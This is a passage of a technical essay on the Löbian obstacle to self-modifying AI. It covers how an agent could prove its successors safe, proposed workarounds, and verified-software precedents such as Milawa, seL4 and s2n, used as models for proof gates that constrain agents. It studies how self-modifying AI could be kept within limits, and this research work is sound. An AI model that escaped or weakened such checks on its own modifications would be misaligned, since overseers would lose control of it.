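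In an introduction quoted in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Patrick LaVictoire explains that Löb's theorem, from 1955, matters to AI research because it shows the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world. This self-reference is especially important where formal verification is involved. It doesn't depend on unlimited computing power, since *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of the theorem for systems with limited memory and speed.

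### A parent, a successor and one missing step

In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model, a parent agent, A1, can build a successor, A0. Each acts only on proofs, and an action is acceptable if it achieves the goal or leads to a harmless default.

Suppose the goal is to move a company's records to a new server, and the default is that nothing changes. Safe(b) means that carrying out action b either moves all the records or changes nothing. A0 may carry out b only after proving Safe(b) in its formal system, T0. Building A0 is also an action, so A1 may do it only after proving, in its system T1, that the result will be the goal or the default.

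If A1 could work out exactly what A0 will do and prove that action safe, it would have little reason to build A0, whose purpose is to find actions that A1 hasn't thought of. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore adopt what they call the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Under this principle, A1 may reason about all of A0's possible actions together but can't know which one A0 will choose.

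Under this restriction, the natural argument for building A0 has four steps.

1. A0 carries out an action b only if T0 proves Safe(b).
2. For every action b, if T0 proves Safe(b), then Safe(b).
3. Therefore, every action that A0 carries out is safe.
4. If A0 carries out no action, nothing changes. So in either case the result is the goal or the default.

Step 1 is an ordinary fact about A0's code, which A1 can prove by showing that every path to an action goes through the proof checker. Step 4 is also easy. Step 2 is the soundness schema for T0, applied to statements about safety. Without it, A1 knows only that A0 will have a proof that its action is safe, not that the action is safe.

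If T1 is strong enough to prove that T0 is sound, the argument works and A1 may build A0. But if both agents use the same system, T, then by Löb's theorem T can prove step 2 for a particular action only if T proves that the action is safe. A1 needs step 2 for every action A0 could take, which might include deleting all the records.

A1 can easily prove that deleting the records is unsafe. But this doesn't prove that A0 won't delete them, because A0 will do so if it finds a proof in T that deletion is safe. Such a proof would contradict A1's, so to rule it out, A1 has to prove that T is consistent. A1 can't do this within T because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

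A0 may still be safe. If T is sound, A0 will never delete the records, and a person who trusts T can easily see this. A1 has found nothing wrong with its successor, and would get the same result if it examined an exact copy of itself.

Giving A1 step 2 as an axiom doesn't let it trust an equally strong successor. If the axiom concerns only the old system T, A1 can approve successors that use T. But A1 itself now uses a stronger system, T plus the axiom, and can't prove that this larger system is sound. If the axiom instead covers the larger system, including the axiom itself, Löb's theorem applies to every φ. The system then proves every statement, including that deleting the records is safe.

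Gödel machines face the same problem. In an online discussion of LaVictoire's *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, someone asked whether Schmidhuber's design avoids the obstacle, and the reply quoted a MIRI paper indicating that it doesn't. Even Schmidhuber's example of an easily justified rewrite, doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher, seems to run into it. The machine can prove that the new subroutine gives the same answers sooner. But to prove that finding later rewrites sooner is valuable, it would have to prove that those rewrites will help. The time saved might be useful for something else, but then the rewrite's value doesn't come from self-improvement.

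### The descending chain

An agent can still approve successors that use a weaker system. Let PA+1 be PA together with the soundness schema for PA, PA+2 be PA+1 together with the soundness schema for PA+1, and so on. The schema here includes versions with variables, such as "for every n, if PA proves that n has this property, then n has it", because step 2 concerns every action at once.

An agent that uses PA+3 can prove that PA+2 is sound, so it can build a successor that uses PA+2. That successor can build one that uses PA+1, which can build one that uses PA. The chain stops there because an agent that uses PA can't approve an equally strong successor. It can still act in the world and build successors that have only part of PA's induction rule.

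| The agent uses | It can approve a successor that uses | Induction that the successor can no longer prove |
|---|---|---|
| PA+3 | PA+2 | up to ε₂ |
| PA+2 | PA+1 | up to ε₁ |
| PA+1 | PA | up to ε₀ |

The right-hand column uses ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity, to measure the mathematical strength lost at each step. After all the finite numbers comes ω, then ω + 1, and much later ω·2, ω² and ω^ω. Taller and taller towers of powers of ω follow, and ε₀ is the first ordinal beyond all of these towers. The next ordinals of the same general kind are ε₁ and ε₂. Induction works along ordinals too. If a property holds at an ordinal whenever it holds at all smaller ones, it holds at every ordinal.

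Gerhard Gentzen proved that PA can justify this kind of induction up to any particular ordinal below ε₀. PA can't justify it up to ε₀ itself, because, as Gentzen also showed, induction that far is enough to prove PA consistent. *A mathematical commitment without computational strength* (2020) shows how PA+1 can do it, and credits Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy with the general result. Gentzen's proof is simple enough to carry out inside PA, so PA can prove that, for each ordinal below ε₀, it has a proof of induction up to that ordinal. PA can't conclude that induction holds for all of them, because that would require relying on proofs it hasn't written out. PA+1 can, because it has the soundness schema for PA, and this gives it induction up to ε₀. A1 needed the same step to go from "A0 will have a proof" to "the action is safe".

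The hydra game illustrates the loss. The player cuts off one of the hydra's heads, and the hydra grows new copies of the part of its body that held the head, with more copies each round. The hydra still always dies eventually, whatever the player does. PA can prove this for hydras of any fixed height but not for all hydras at once, which takes induction up to ε₀. Suppose an agent that uses PA+1 has a program that accepts any hydra and plays until it dies. The agent can prove that this program always stops, but a successor that uses PA can't. If the successor's rules forbid programs that might run forever, it would have to refuse a program that the original agent could approve.

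The higher steps follow the same pattern. In *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, Pakhomov and Walsh (2018) proved a version of it for ACA₀, a system closely related to PA that also deals with sets of numbers. They measured a theory's strength by the ordinals along which it can justify induction. Adding their soundness principle α times, each time for the system built so far, raises that measure to ε_α.

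For an agent that manages software, the lost mathematics probably matters less than the limited number of successors. Outside logic, proving that a program halts rarely requires induction up to ε₀. But an agent that starts at PA+1000 and replaces itself every hour with a successor that relies on its own proofs would reach PA in about six weeks.

### Why a higher starting point doesn't help

Designers could start the agent at a higher level. The system PA+ω contains all the axioms of PA+1, PA+2, PA+3 and so on, so an agent that uses it can approve a successor at any finite level, but it has to choose one. If it picks PA+1,000,000, that successor has a million steps left. From PA+ω·2, an agent can drop to PA+(ω + 1,000,000), go down a million steps to PA+ω, and then choose another finite number.

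Larger ordinals allow more of these choices, but every chain still ends, because a strictly decreasing sequence of ordinals is always finite. Replacing PA with ZF, the usual axioms of set theory, doesn't change this. ZF proves that PA is sound, and an agent using ZF can approve many systems that an agent using PA can't. But the agent using ZF can't prove that ZF is sound, so it can't approve a successor that also uses ZF.

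The designers also need to give the agent a finite description of the ordinals involved, and a system's strength depends on that description as well as on the ordinal. Walsh recounts how Alan Turing found the same problem in a similar sequence of systems, each of which added the statement that the previous one was consistent. Turing proved that these systems can prove any true statement of the form "every number passes this test", where the test is a calculation, by level ω + 1. But his proof builds the truth of the statement into a peculiar description of the sequence. Checking whether the description is acceptable requires already knowing whether the statement is true, and Turing wrote that the theorem was "of no value".

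This argument from ordinals applies only to chains that add soundness in the regular way. Pakhomov and Walsh note that logicians can construct endless sequences of artificial but sound theories in which each theory proves that the next is consistent. So a chain of trust can in principle go on forever if the agents need to prove only consistency. Pakhomov and Walsh also proved that, for sound theories containing ACA₀, the chain can't go on forever if each theory has to meet the stronger requirement of proving that all the next theory's theorems of the form "for every set of numbers, ..." are true. One of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's own ways around the obstacle uses an artificial sequence that never reaches a bottom.

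### What Yudkowsky and Herreshoff claimed

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented the obstacle as a first formal difficulty in describing a stable self-modifying agent, and said explicitly that it would not prevent anyone from building AI. In their abstract, they report technical methods that avoid the obstacle and an extension to deterministic environments that the agent only partly knows. They call their extension to probabilities "very crude" and say the underlying puzzles are only partially addressed.

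Yudkowsky (2013) explained the use of proofs in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. An agent that modifies itself many times shouldn't face a new, independent risk of catastrophe each time. Even a one-in-a-thousand risk per modification gives a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe over a thousand modifications. Tests on sample problems leave some risk of this kind, while a proof from true axioms doesn't. Yudkowsky thought something like proof might suit certain modifications at certain stages of development, particularly changes to code that affects how the agent represents its goals. Such changes happen inside a computer chip, which behaves far more predictably than the world outside.

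Yudkowsky also wrote that the paper's content was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work", and defended the work by comparing it to chess. He argued that someone who can't give a recipe for perfect play with unlimited computing power doesn't understand chess well enough to write a practical program, even though the recipe itself wouldn't be practical. He admitted he couldn't be certain the comparison held for self-modifying AI. The comparison seems a fair reason to study the simple case, but it gives no estimate of how often a real agent would need the step that Löb's theorem blocks.

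Yudkowsky considered two other problems deeper than the Löbian obstacle. The first is that a theorem stays proved whatever else the agent learns, but new evidence can lower the probability that a successor is safe. The second is that nobody had a good rule for how an agent with limited computing power should choose among successors. Such an agent can't find the best possible successor, and accepting any successor that meets a fixed standard is too weak a rule. In the records example, it would allow a successor that never does anything. Yudkowsky also thought Schmidhuber's rule, which compares switching now with continuing to search, was underspecified.

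The paper left open what basic decision rule a self-modifying agent should use if it reasons with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) took up that question for agents that maximize expected utility. It credits Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically.

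## Are there ways round the Löbian obstacle, and does a practical proof gate need them?

Researchers have proposed several ways for an agent to approve a successor as strong as itself, including probabilistic reasoning. None of them can use the general step from "T proves that this action is safe" to "this action is safe", where T is the formal system both agents use, because Löb's theorem rules it out. Some offer a weaker guarantee, some add stronger axioms, and some give up proofs. A gate for today's agents mostly doesn't need these methods, because it can check the actual code of each new version, so the old version doesn't have to establish in advance that everything its successors might prove is true.

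### A promise for an unspecified number of steps

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper includes a construction called parametric polymorphism. In outline, it adds to PA a constant, κ (kappa), which stands for a whole number that the axioms never specify. The enlarged system, T, has a restricted form of the soundness schema:

**if κ > 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).**

T can therefore rely on its own proofs, but the conclusion it gets is about a number one smaller.

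Suppose the agent that moves a company's records to a new server may act only after proving that no records will be lost in the next κ steps, and it wants to hand over to a successor that uses the same rule and the same proof system. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. If κ is larger, the successor will act only when it has a proof that no records will be lost in the κ steps after the handover. The schema lets the first agent conclude from this that no records will be lost in the first κ − 1 of those steps. The handover itself takes one step, and the agent can check directly that it loses nothing, which completes the proof for κ steps. The successor can use the same argument to hand over to its own successor, and so on indefinitely.

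Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the schema never returns exactly the statement that T proved. T's theorems are also true for every ordinary value of κ, because the schema has no effect when κ is 0, and when κ is n it relies only on the theorems being true for n − 1. An outsider who follows this argument can conclude that the agents will never lose records.

The agents can't conclude this themselves. They can't even prove that κ is at least 1, so each has a guarantee of unknown length. In the discussion of Squark's *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* (2014), someone suggested that the chain must end when an agent discovers that κ is too small. The reply was that the agents never discover anything about κ and can always build another agent like themselves.

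This way of using κ suits goals about avoiding something, but it fails for a goal such as "the records will reach the new server within κ steps", which is false when κ is 0 unless the records are already there.

Any agent that fully trusts its successors has trouble with goals that have no deadline. Fallenstein and Nate Soares discuss the standard example, the procrastination paradox, in their 2015 paper *Vingean Reflection*. An agent must make sure that a button is pressed someday, no matter when. It can press the button today or leave the job to tomorrow's successor, which acts only on a proof that the button will eventually be pressed. If the agent can assume that whatever its successor proves is true, it can leave the job to the successor. Every later agent can reason the same way, so they all have proofs that the button will be pressed, but none of them presses it. A way round the obstacle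 that allowed this reasoning would therefore let agents prove something false.

Fallenstein and Soares thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on proofs. They studied proofs because proofs were then the best available formal model of how an agent might reason about a successor whose actions it can't predict.

### Acting on what is assertible

Even an assistant that only proves theorems raises a version of the problem. Suppose a machine may delete a backup once it has proved that the new copy is complete, and it asks an assistant that uses the same formal system to find the proof. Weaver (2013) points out in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* that when the assistant reports success, the machine knows a proof exists but still can't act. It first has to check the proof line by line, although it already knows what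 the result will be. A proof gate checks proofs this way anyway, so the requirement becomes a real obstacle only when a short argument shows that a proof exists but the proof itself is too long to write out.

Weaver's remedy is a new predicate, "assertible", which applies to a sentence when there is a perfect justification for it. The system can infer "φ is assertible" from φ, but it has no axiom for the reverse inference. It can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the system can't conclude that they are all true. A separate licensing rule lets the machine act on "φ is assertible" wherever it could have acted on φ.

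Weaver proves that, if the underlying arithmetic axioms are true, the system never proves a false statement of arithmetic or proves that one is assertible. The machine can therefore rely on the licensing rule for arithmetic statements. One drawback is that "either φ is assertible or it isn't" is no longer a law of the logic. Another is that the designers, rather than the machine, take the missing step when they write the licensing rule.

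A successor that acts independently is harder to approve, because the first agent must vouch for every judgement the successor could make. One of two approaches Weaver suggests is to let the successor think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean protecting part of its code from rewriting.

The other uses layers of assertibility. The first agent may act once it has proved that its goal is assertible κ₁ levels deep ("it is assertible that it is assertible that ..."). The second agent needs κ₂ levels and the third κ₃, with each number one lower than the last. Relying on the second agent's proof adds one level to κ₂, which gives the κ₁ levels the first agent needs.

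No sequence of ordinary whole numbers can go down by one forever. The axioms are still consistent, because any single proof uses only finitely many of them, but together they describe numbers that ordinary arithmetic doesn't contain. Weaver finds something similarly nonstandard in both of the 2013 paper's constructions and thinks it is probably unavoidable for the problem as posed.

### Stronger axioms in a real proof assistant

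Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented some of these ideas. Their 2015 paper *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* describes a tool that proves statements of the form "if φ is provable, then φ". The tool is for HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic, which allows statements about all functions or all properties as well as all numbers.

It can do this because it assumes that a large cardinal exists. A large cardinal is an infinite set so big that the usual axioms of set theory can't prove it exists. With such a set, it is possible to build a model of higher-order logic inside higher-order logic. Everything provable is true in the model, and the tool proves, for the particular φ, that φ means the same inside the model as outside.

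"Provable" here means provable without the extra assumption, so this is one step down the chain in which a stronger system approves a weaker one. To go further, Fallenstein and Kumar assumed an infinite series of large cardinals and developed "model polymorphism", which is related to the κ construction and intended for verifying systems that can replace themselves. This provides a working soundness principle in a widely used proof assistant, but relying on it requires accepting axioms that ordinary software proofs never need.

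### Changing the logic of knowledge

Another proposal modifies the logics that philosophers and game theorists use to describe what agents know. These usually contain the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, which has the same form as the soundness schema. Many also include positive introspection, the principle that an agent who knows something knows that it knows it. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) shows that if a logic has both principles and the agent can consider self-referring sentences, Löb's theorem follows and the agent "knows" every statement, true or false. Ahrenbach offers two logics without positive introspection, in which the usual proof of Löb's theorem no longer works.

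This doesn't help a proof gate. A theory of knowledge can leave out introspection, but the equivalent for proofs is that T can confirm its own proofs by calculation, which can't be left out because it is a theorem of arithmetic. Ahrenbach also proves nothing about successors.

Ahrenbach's new logics also have a more basic problem. He designed them for agents that can form self-referential sentences like L below, but they are consistent only for agents that can't. Let L be the sentence "the agent does not know L". If the agent knew L, then L would be true, so the agent wouldn't know it. Therefore the agent doesn't know L, which is what L states, so L is a theorem. But both logics include the rule that the agent knows every theorem, so the agent does know L, which is a contradiction. Richard Montague published a general form of this argument in 1963, and the argument doesn't use introspection.

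### Agents that maximize expected utility

Demski and colleagues drop the requirement that an agent prove its actions safe. Their agents instead choose the action with the highest expected utility, and they redefine "tiling" to mean that an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

Many decision rules fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has seen heads and takes that result as given will refuse to pay. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average, so the agent would have wanted to rewrite itself as one that pays. An agent that follows updateless decision theory avoids this conflict because it always takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything.

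In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete plan for every situation at once. If the outcome depends only on what the agent does, not on its internal code, no plan that includes self-modification can beat a plan with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision and never has to trust a later one. A realistic agent also couldn't work out its whole plan in advance.

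A second version chooses one action at a time, which can go wrong when the agent's choices need to fit together. In their example, the agent chooses between a green and a red button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to choose red on the other occasion, it chooses red now. An agent with this problem could gain from rewriting itself, so any tiling theorem has to exclude such cases. The main theorem makes five assumptions:

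- Forcing a later response by self-modification is worth exactly as much as only pretending to modify and then giving that response anyway.
- Each modification changes the agent's response in exactly one situation and can't force further modifications.
- The agent expects a later choice, made by maximizing, to be worth at least as much as the best choice it could fix now.
- The best response in the later situation, considered alone, is also the best in combination with the present action.
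- The agent knows that it will follow this decision rule in every situation.

At best, modifying itself commits the agent to the later response that goes best with its present action. By the third assumption, the agent expects to do at least as well by calculating that response later. By the fourth and fifth, its ordinary rule will calculate the same response, so the agent gains nothing by modifying itself.

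The agent doesn't need to know what it will do later, so the theorem respects the Vingean principle, but only just. Demski and colleagues compare the third assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The proof also needs a probability distribution that can describe itself, and the methods they know for this are not computationally feasible. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the third assumption by allowing the agent to misjudge the value of its later choice, and shows that the error carries through to the conclusion without growing. For an agent that learns under suitable conditions, the average error shrinks to zero. The agent could still occasionally make large mistakes, though, and a single bad self-modification could be permanent.

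The larger limitation for a proof gate is that the theorem only gives conditions under which an agent has no reason to change its decision rule. The model assumes that thinking takes no time or computing power, so a faster subroutine has no value in it, and an agent can't use the theorem to decide which useful changes to accept.

Demski has nevertheless given up on the Löbian approach. The reason, given in an online discussion, is that probabilistic results look strong enough and need "much less suspicious-looking solutions". Demski also thinks it is a mistake to try to prove that every action is safe, and that it would be better to prove safety properties of the system as a whole and then prove, under reasonable assumptions, that those properties tile.

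### The 2013 dispute

People were already arguing in 2013 about whether real systems needed any of this, including in the comments on *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery*, a post by Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI. Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student who had worked on verification, objected there that people predict their own behaviour without running into Löb's theorem. He added that programmers routinely prove facts about programs, although no method works for all programs.

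Steinhardt then proposed a way for an agent to replace the function that chooses its actions. The agent only has to find one replacement that it can reason about, rather than judge every possible one. It could sort the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and list every move between groups that the new function might cause, adding extra moves where it isn't sure. Checking whether those moves can ever lead to a bad group is then a finite calculation. More generally, the agent could require a proof of safety for every modification. This would exclude some safe changes that have no proof, but Steinhardt didn't consider that a serious restriction.

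Fallenstein replied that this was the obvious strategy and the starting point for MIRI's work. Steinhardt trusted his gate because a change with a safety proof is safe. An agent must be able to draw the same conclusion when it builds a successor that will make its own changes, but Löb's theorem prevents it from doing so in general. This difficulty is unrelated to safe changes that lack proofs.

To show why the agent would need it, Fallenstein imagined a chain of a million AIs. The 999,999th, which is much smarter than the first, builds the millionth using design principles that neither the first AI nor its programmers understand. Nobody at the start can inspect the millionth design, so the programmers can only argue that it will be safe because each AI in the chain builds only safe successors. The first AI has to be able to make the same argument.

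Steinhardt found this too abstract, and said that all the examples he knew from AI and program verification suggested the opposite. Fallenstein conceded that she couldn't describe a real self-rewriting AI that met the obstacle, but said she couldn't describe any real general AI either. Their main disagreement was over whether some form of reasoning, closer to human thought than to formal logic, is both unaffected by Löb's theorem and safe enough for repeated self-modification. Steinhardt thought there probably was one, while Fallenstein thought it unlikely. Paul Christiano, who had worked with MIRI on self-referring probabilities, took a middle position. He said that nobody had a formal account of the thought "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality", and that this gap was interesting whether or not it mattered in practice.

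In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, Fallenstein had explained why she wanted proofs. Like Yudkowsky, she wanted each of an AI's billions of rewrites to carry only a tiny risk. Experiments can't show that a risk is so small, because nobody can simulate beforehand how an early rewrite will turn out after the AI has become vastly more capable. She expected a realistic AI to handle most things with probabilities and to use logic for theorems about its own parts. Steinhardt had suggested using martingales, a statistical tool that can limit the total risk over a long run without requiring the same tiny risk at every step. Fallenstein accepted that this gives more flexibility, but most steps would still need extremely high confidence.

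Steinhardt and Fallenstein were discussing different kinds of proof. Steinhardt's examples are proofs about code that already exists, while Fallenstein's chain needs a proof about code that later agents will write for reasons nobody yet knows. A system that could replace its own proof checker already existed in 2013, and it needed only proofs about existing code.

### Milawa, a prover that replaces its own checker

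Jared Davis built the theorem prover Milawa for his 2009 doctoral thesis at the University of Texas at Austin. Its core is a proof checker of about 2,000 lines of Lisp. At first the checker accepts only proofs written in very small steps, which makes it easy to trust but makes the proofs extremely long. Milawa avoids such long proofs by upgrading the checker.

1. The user writes a new checker as a function in Milawa's own logic. The new checker accepts larger steps, such as rearranging a long formula all at once.
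2. The user states the obligation: whenever the new checker accepts a proof of φ, there is also a proof of φ that follows the original rules.
3. The current checker checks a proof of this obligation.
4. The user tells Milawa to switch. The core confirms that it has a theorem of the required form about exactly this function, and from then on it uses the new checker.

Davis went through eleven levels this way, each making the next one easier to verify. The last level accepts rewriting and induction as single steps. The proofs took up about four gigabytes in total.

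The obstacle doesn't arise because of how the obligation ends. In the notation for provability, Milawa proves

**if the new checker accepts a proof of φ, then □φ.**

Milawa never has to prove that □φ implies φ. To show that the new checker may rearrange a long formula in one step, for instance, Davis only had to show that a series of small steps can always do the same. This is an ordinary fact about strings of symbols that doesn't depend on whether the formulas are true. The logic stays fixed, and the final criterion is always whether a proof exists under the original rules. Milawa can therefore become much faster but can never prove anything that was unprovable at the start.

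A Gödel machine would have to prove that a faster proof searcher leads to better results, whereas Milawa only has to prove that anything a faster checker accepts is also provable under the old rules.

Something still has to infer φ from "φ has a proof". Milawa's core does so whenever it records φ as a theorem after the new checker accepts it, and Davis took responsibility for that inference when he wrote the core. The inference is safe only if the logic's theorems about which proofs exist are true, and consistency doesn't guarantee that. Suppose T is PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". By Gödel's second theorem, T is consistent if PA is. But T proves that PA proves every formula, and therefore that T does too. A prover based on T could then prove the obligation for any new checker, including one that accepts every formula, and would install that checker.

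Milawa's logic contains no such axiom, and there is strong outside evidence that it is sound. Magnus Myreen and Davis used HOL4 to prove that every theorem of the logic is true and that Milawa's core follows the logic. They combined this proof with a verified Lisp system to cover the machine code as well. HOL4 can prove that Milawa's logic is sound because HOL4's own logic is stronger.

### Candle

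Candle, which Oskar Abrahamsson, Myreen, Kumar and Thomas Sewell presented in 2022, is a verified version of the proof assistant HOL Light. Its developers proved in HOL4 that every fact Candle exports is valid in higher-order logic. They used the verified programming language CakeML to extend this proof down to the machine code. Users can write and run new proof-finding programs inside Candle, but those programs can create theorems only by calling a small kernel that never changes.

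Candle therefore doesn't need Milawa's switching procedure, but its kernel has to check every large step as a series of small ones. The problem of self-trust still arises in proving Candle sound. HOL4 and Candle use essentially the same logic, so HOL4 can't prove outright that Candle's logic is sound. The soundness proof instead assumes that a suitable universe of sets exists. The developers state this assumption openly, and a user who accepts it can rely on Candle without Candle proving anything about itself.

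### Which gates meet the obstacle

A proof gate for an agent can work like Candle, with a fixed checker outside the agent. Suppose each new version must come with a proof that its code keeps spending within the limit and that it can change itself only through the gate. If the checker's logic is sound, every installed version keeps within the limit. People make this argument once, when they decide to trust the gate, and no version of the agent has to prove it. The first version doesn't have to prove anything about the millionth, because the gate checks each version before it is installed.

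This answers Fallenstein's example only if someone can still write a proof about the millionth version's code. That version may be far too complex for people to understand, but it or its predecessor can supply the proof, and checking the proof doesn't require understanding the design. The property also has to be one that people could state at the beginning, which includes a spending limit but not "this AI will have good effects on the world".

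An outside checker isn't always enough to avoid the obstacle. Suppose a new version may transfer money whenever it has proved, in the gate's own logic, that the transfer is legal, and the gate requires a proof that all its transfers will be legal. The natural argument is that the agent will have a proof for each transfer and that whatever it proves is true. The second step again requires the soundness schema. Designers can avoid this by making the agent submit each proof to the outside checker before the transfer. The gate then needs a proof only that no transfer can happen without the checker's approval, which is a fact about the code.

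| What the gate has to prove | Does the Löbian obstacle arise? |
|---|---|
| This version's code keeps a stated limit | No, if the proof relies on what the code does and not on the truth of the agent's future proofs |
| A new checker accepts only what the original rules could prove | No; Milawa does this |
| A successor that acts on its own proofs in the same logic, with no further check, will always act safely | Yes, when the successor's choices are open-ended |
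| A new checker with extra axioms accepts only true statements | Yes; people have to decide whether to trust the new axioms |

The first two rows cover most of the changes that today's agents make to their scaffolds. A participant in the 2013 thread described a robot that bakes cakes next to a button that kills a puppy, with a safety module that vetoes any plan that might press the button. The module can approve an edit that replaces a slow sorting routine with a faster one if it has a proof that both routines return the same list and the new routine passes a check on running time and memory. It doesn't have to prove anything about its own soundness.

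## What has verified software shown about proving every change?

The closest precedent for a proof requirement is proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s so that a computer could safely run programs from strangers. The supplier attaches a formal proof to the program, and the receiver only has to check it. Other teams have since kept verified software in use while changing it, and some have published how much work the changes took.

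### Programs that arrive with a proof

The exchange works as follows, as Necula described in *Proof-Carrying Code* in 1997.

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy, such as a list of the memory a program may read.
2. The supplier runs a fixed procedure that goes through the machine code and produces a formula. If the formula is provable, the program obeys the policy.
3. The supplier proves the formula and sends the program with the proof.
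4. The receiver runs the same procedure on the program it received and checks that the proof establishes the resulting formula.
5. If the proof passes, the program runs without any further safety checks.

The receiver doesn't need to know who wrote the program. Altering the program or the proof in transit will usually make the check fail, and if the check still succeeds, the altered program is safe too. The receiver only has to trust the policy, the procedure that produces the formula, and the proof checker, whose rules fit in a couple of pages of code.

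Necula tried this on packet filters, small programs that pick out the network traffic an application wants. They run inside the operating system's kernel, which has full control of the machine, so a faulty filter can do great damage. Filters were usually written in a restricted language, BPF, which the kernel interpreted while checking every memory access. Necula's filters were hand-written machine code with proofs that they met the same safety policy, and they ran ten times as fast as BPF filters. Each filter's proof had to be checked only once, which took a few milliseconds.

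These filters had no loops, and a simple program could find their proofs automatically. Proofs about loops require invariants, and Necula doubted that the method would scale to programs of realistic size. He suggested letting the supplier change the program to make it easier to prove, which would suit a self-modifying agent well. If nobody can prove that an array access always stays in bounds, the supplier can add a line that checks the bounds first, and the proof becomes easy.

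### When the receiver has to find the proof

Linux took a different approach with eBPF, the successor to BPF. The supplier sends a program without a proof, and a part of the kernel called the verifier checks whether it is safe. The verifier follows the possible paths through the program, tracking which values are memory addresses and the range of values each number could have. It rejects any program that might read forbidden memory or run forever. Because its estimates are rough, it also rejects some safe programs.

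This is much easier for suppliers, but it puts a long and complicated analysis inside the trusted base. At the 2020 Pwn2Own hacking contest, Manfred Paul used an error in how the verifier tracked 32-bit numbers to gain full control of a Linux machine from an ordinary user account. In 2023 a Google testing tool found another error. The verifier saves time by skipping a path if it has already approved a similar situation, but it sometimes treated two situations as similar when they weren't. An attacker could use this to read and write any kernel memory.

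Errors like these are a good reason to have the agent search for proofs and the proof gate only check them.

### What it cost to change seL4

Necula's policies covered narrow properties such as memory safety. The proof of the operating-system kernel seL4 covers its full behaviour, showing that the C code does only what the specification allows. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, reported that the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and the proof had 200,000 lines. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20. Nine of those 20 went into reusable tools and libraries, and the team expected the proof for a similar kernel to take about six person-years. The proof left out 1,200 lines of start-up code and 600 lines of assembly, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4.

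Students' projects and an effort to move the kernel to another type of processor had uncovered 16 defects in its C code before verification began in earnest. The proof uncovered another 144. Most were simple slips such as typing errors, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

Klein and colleagues also recorded what happened to the proof when they changed the kernel.

| Change | Size of the change | Work to repair the proof |
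|---|---|---|
| Local optimisations that leave behaviour the same | Small | Low, and roughly in proportion to the change |
| A new system call that runs a short sequence of existing ones | One day to design and write | Less than one person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12% of the prototype's code altered and another 37% added | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | Less than 5% of the code | About one person-year |

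The last change was small but took 17% of the original proof effort. In seL4, a program can act only if it holds a capability, a token that grants a permission. The new feature gave whoever received a message a capability to answer it once, which the kernel then deleted. Until then, the kernel had created and deleted capabilities only under tightly controlled conditions. Now it had to do so in many more places, and some of the facts that had made this safe did not hold there. The team had to write special-case proofs or change the invariants, and each changed invariant needed a new proof for the whole kernel.

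The number of lines in an edit is therefore a poor guide to how much proof work it requires. The number of invariants it disturbs matters more. The same was true in the small spending-limit example, where falling back to a cheaper model added one case to the proof, while running calls in parallel required a new invariant.

The seL4 team has kept changing the kernel and its proofs since 2009, and has found it hard to predict how much work repairing the proofs will take. It also extended the guarantee to the binary, the file that the processor runs, so users no longer have to trust the C compiler. The verified code no longer needed fixes for implementation bugs, which are a common kind of edit.

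### Proofs that rerun by themselves

s2n is Amazon's open-source implementation of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. Its developers change the code constantly and mostly don't write proofs, so Amazon needed proofs that took less work to repair. Since November 2016, the s2n build system has rerun a set of proofs on every proposed change, alongside the ordinary tests. Developers see a failed proof just as they would see a failed test.

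After each edit, a tool translates the new C code into a formula that describes everything the code computes, and an automated solver checks that the formula agrees with the specification. There is no long written proof to repair for this part. If a developer rewrites the inside of a function without changing its results, the solver usually confirms that without help. People have to step in mainly when a change affects a function's inputs or the data structures that the proof mentions.

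In about the first year, the build system ran the proofs 956 times, and people had to update them three times. All three updates were ready before code review finished. Many of the runs involved changes to other parts of s2n, so the share of relevant edits that needed a proof update was higher than three in 956.

Writing the proofs took about three months for each of two cryptographic components and eight months for the handshake that opens a connection. The handshake proof revealed a bug. The team keeps deliberately broken versions of the code and checks that the proofs fail on them, which would be a sensible routine for any proof gate.

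This automation limits what the proofs cover. One component, HMAC, lets a receiver detect whether someone has tampered with a message. The solver can handle only messages of a fixed length, so the build system checks 108 combinations of six message lengths, three key lengths and six hash functions, which takes about ten minutes. For each combination, the proof covers every possible message of that length, but TLS allows thousands of other message lengths. The proof also assumes that the hash functions are correct.

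The proofs cover only some components and some message lengths, so Dodds, Launchbury and Magill overstate the result in *Formal Methods at Scale* when they write that these checks mean "incorrect code cannot enter production". They also report that proofs can often rerun automatically, but only if people design them carefully at the start. The three repairs in s2n's first year support this.

### Proving a model and testing the product

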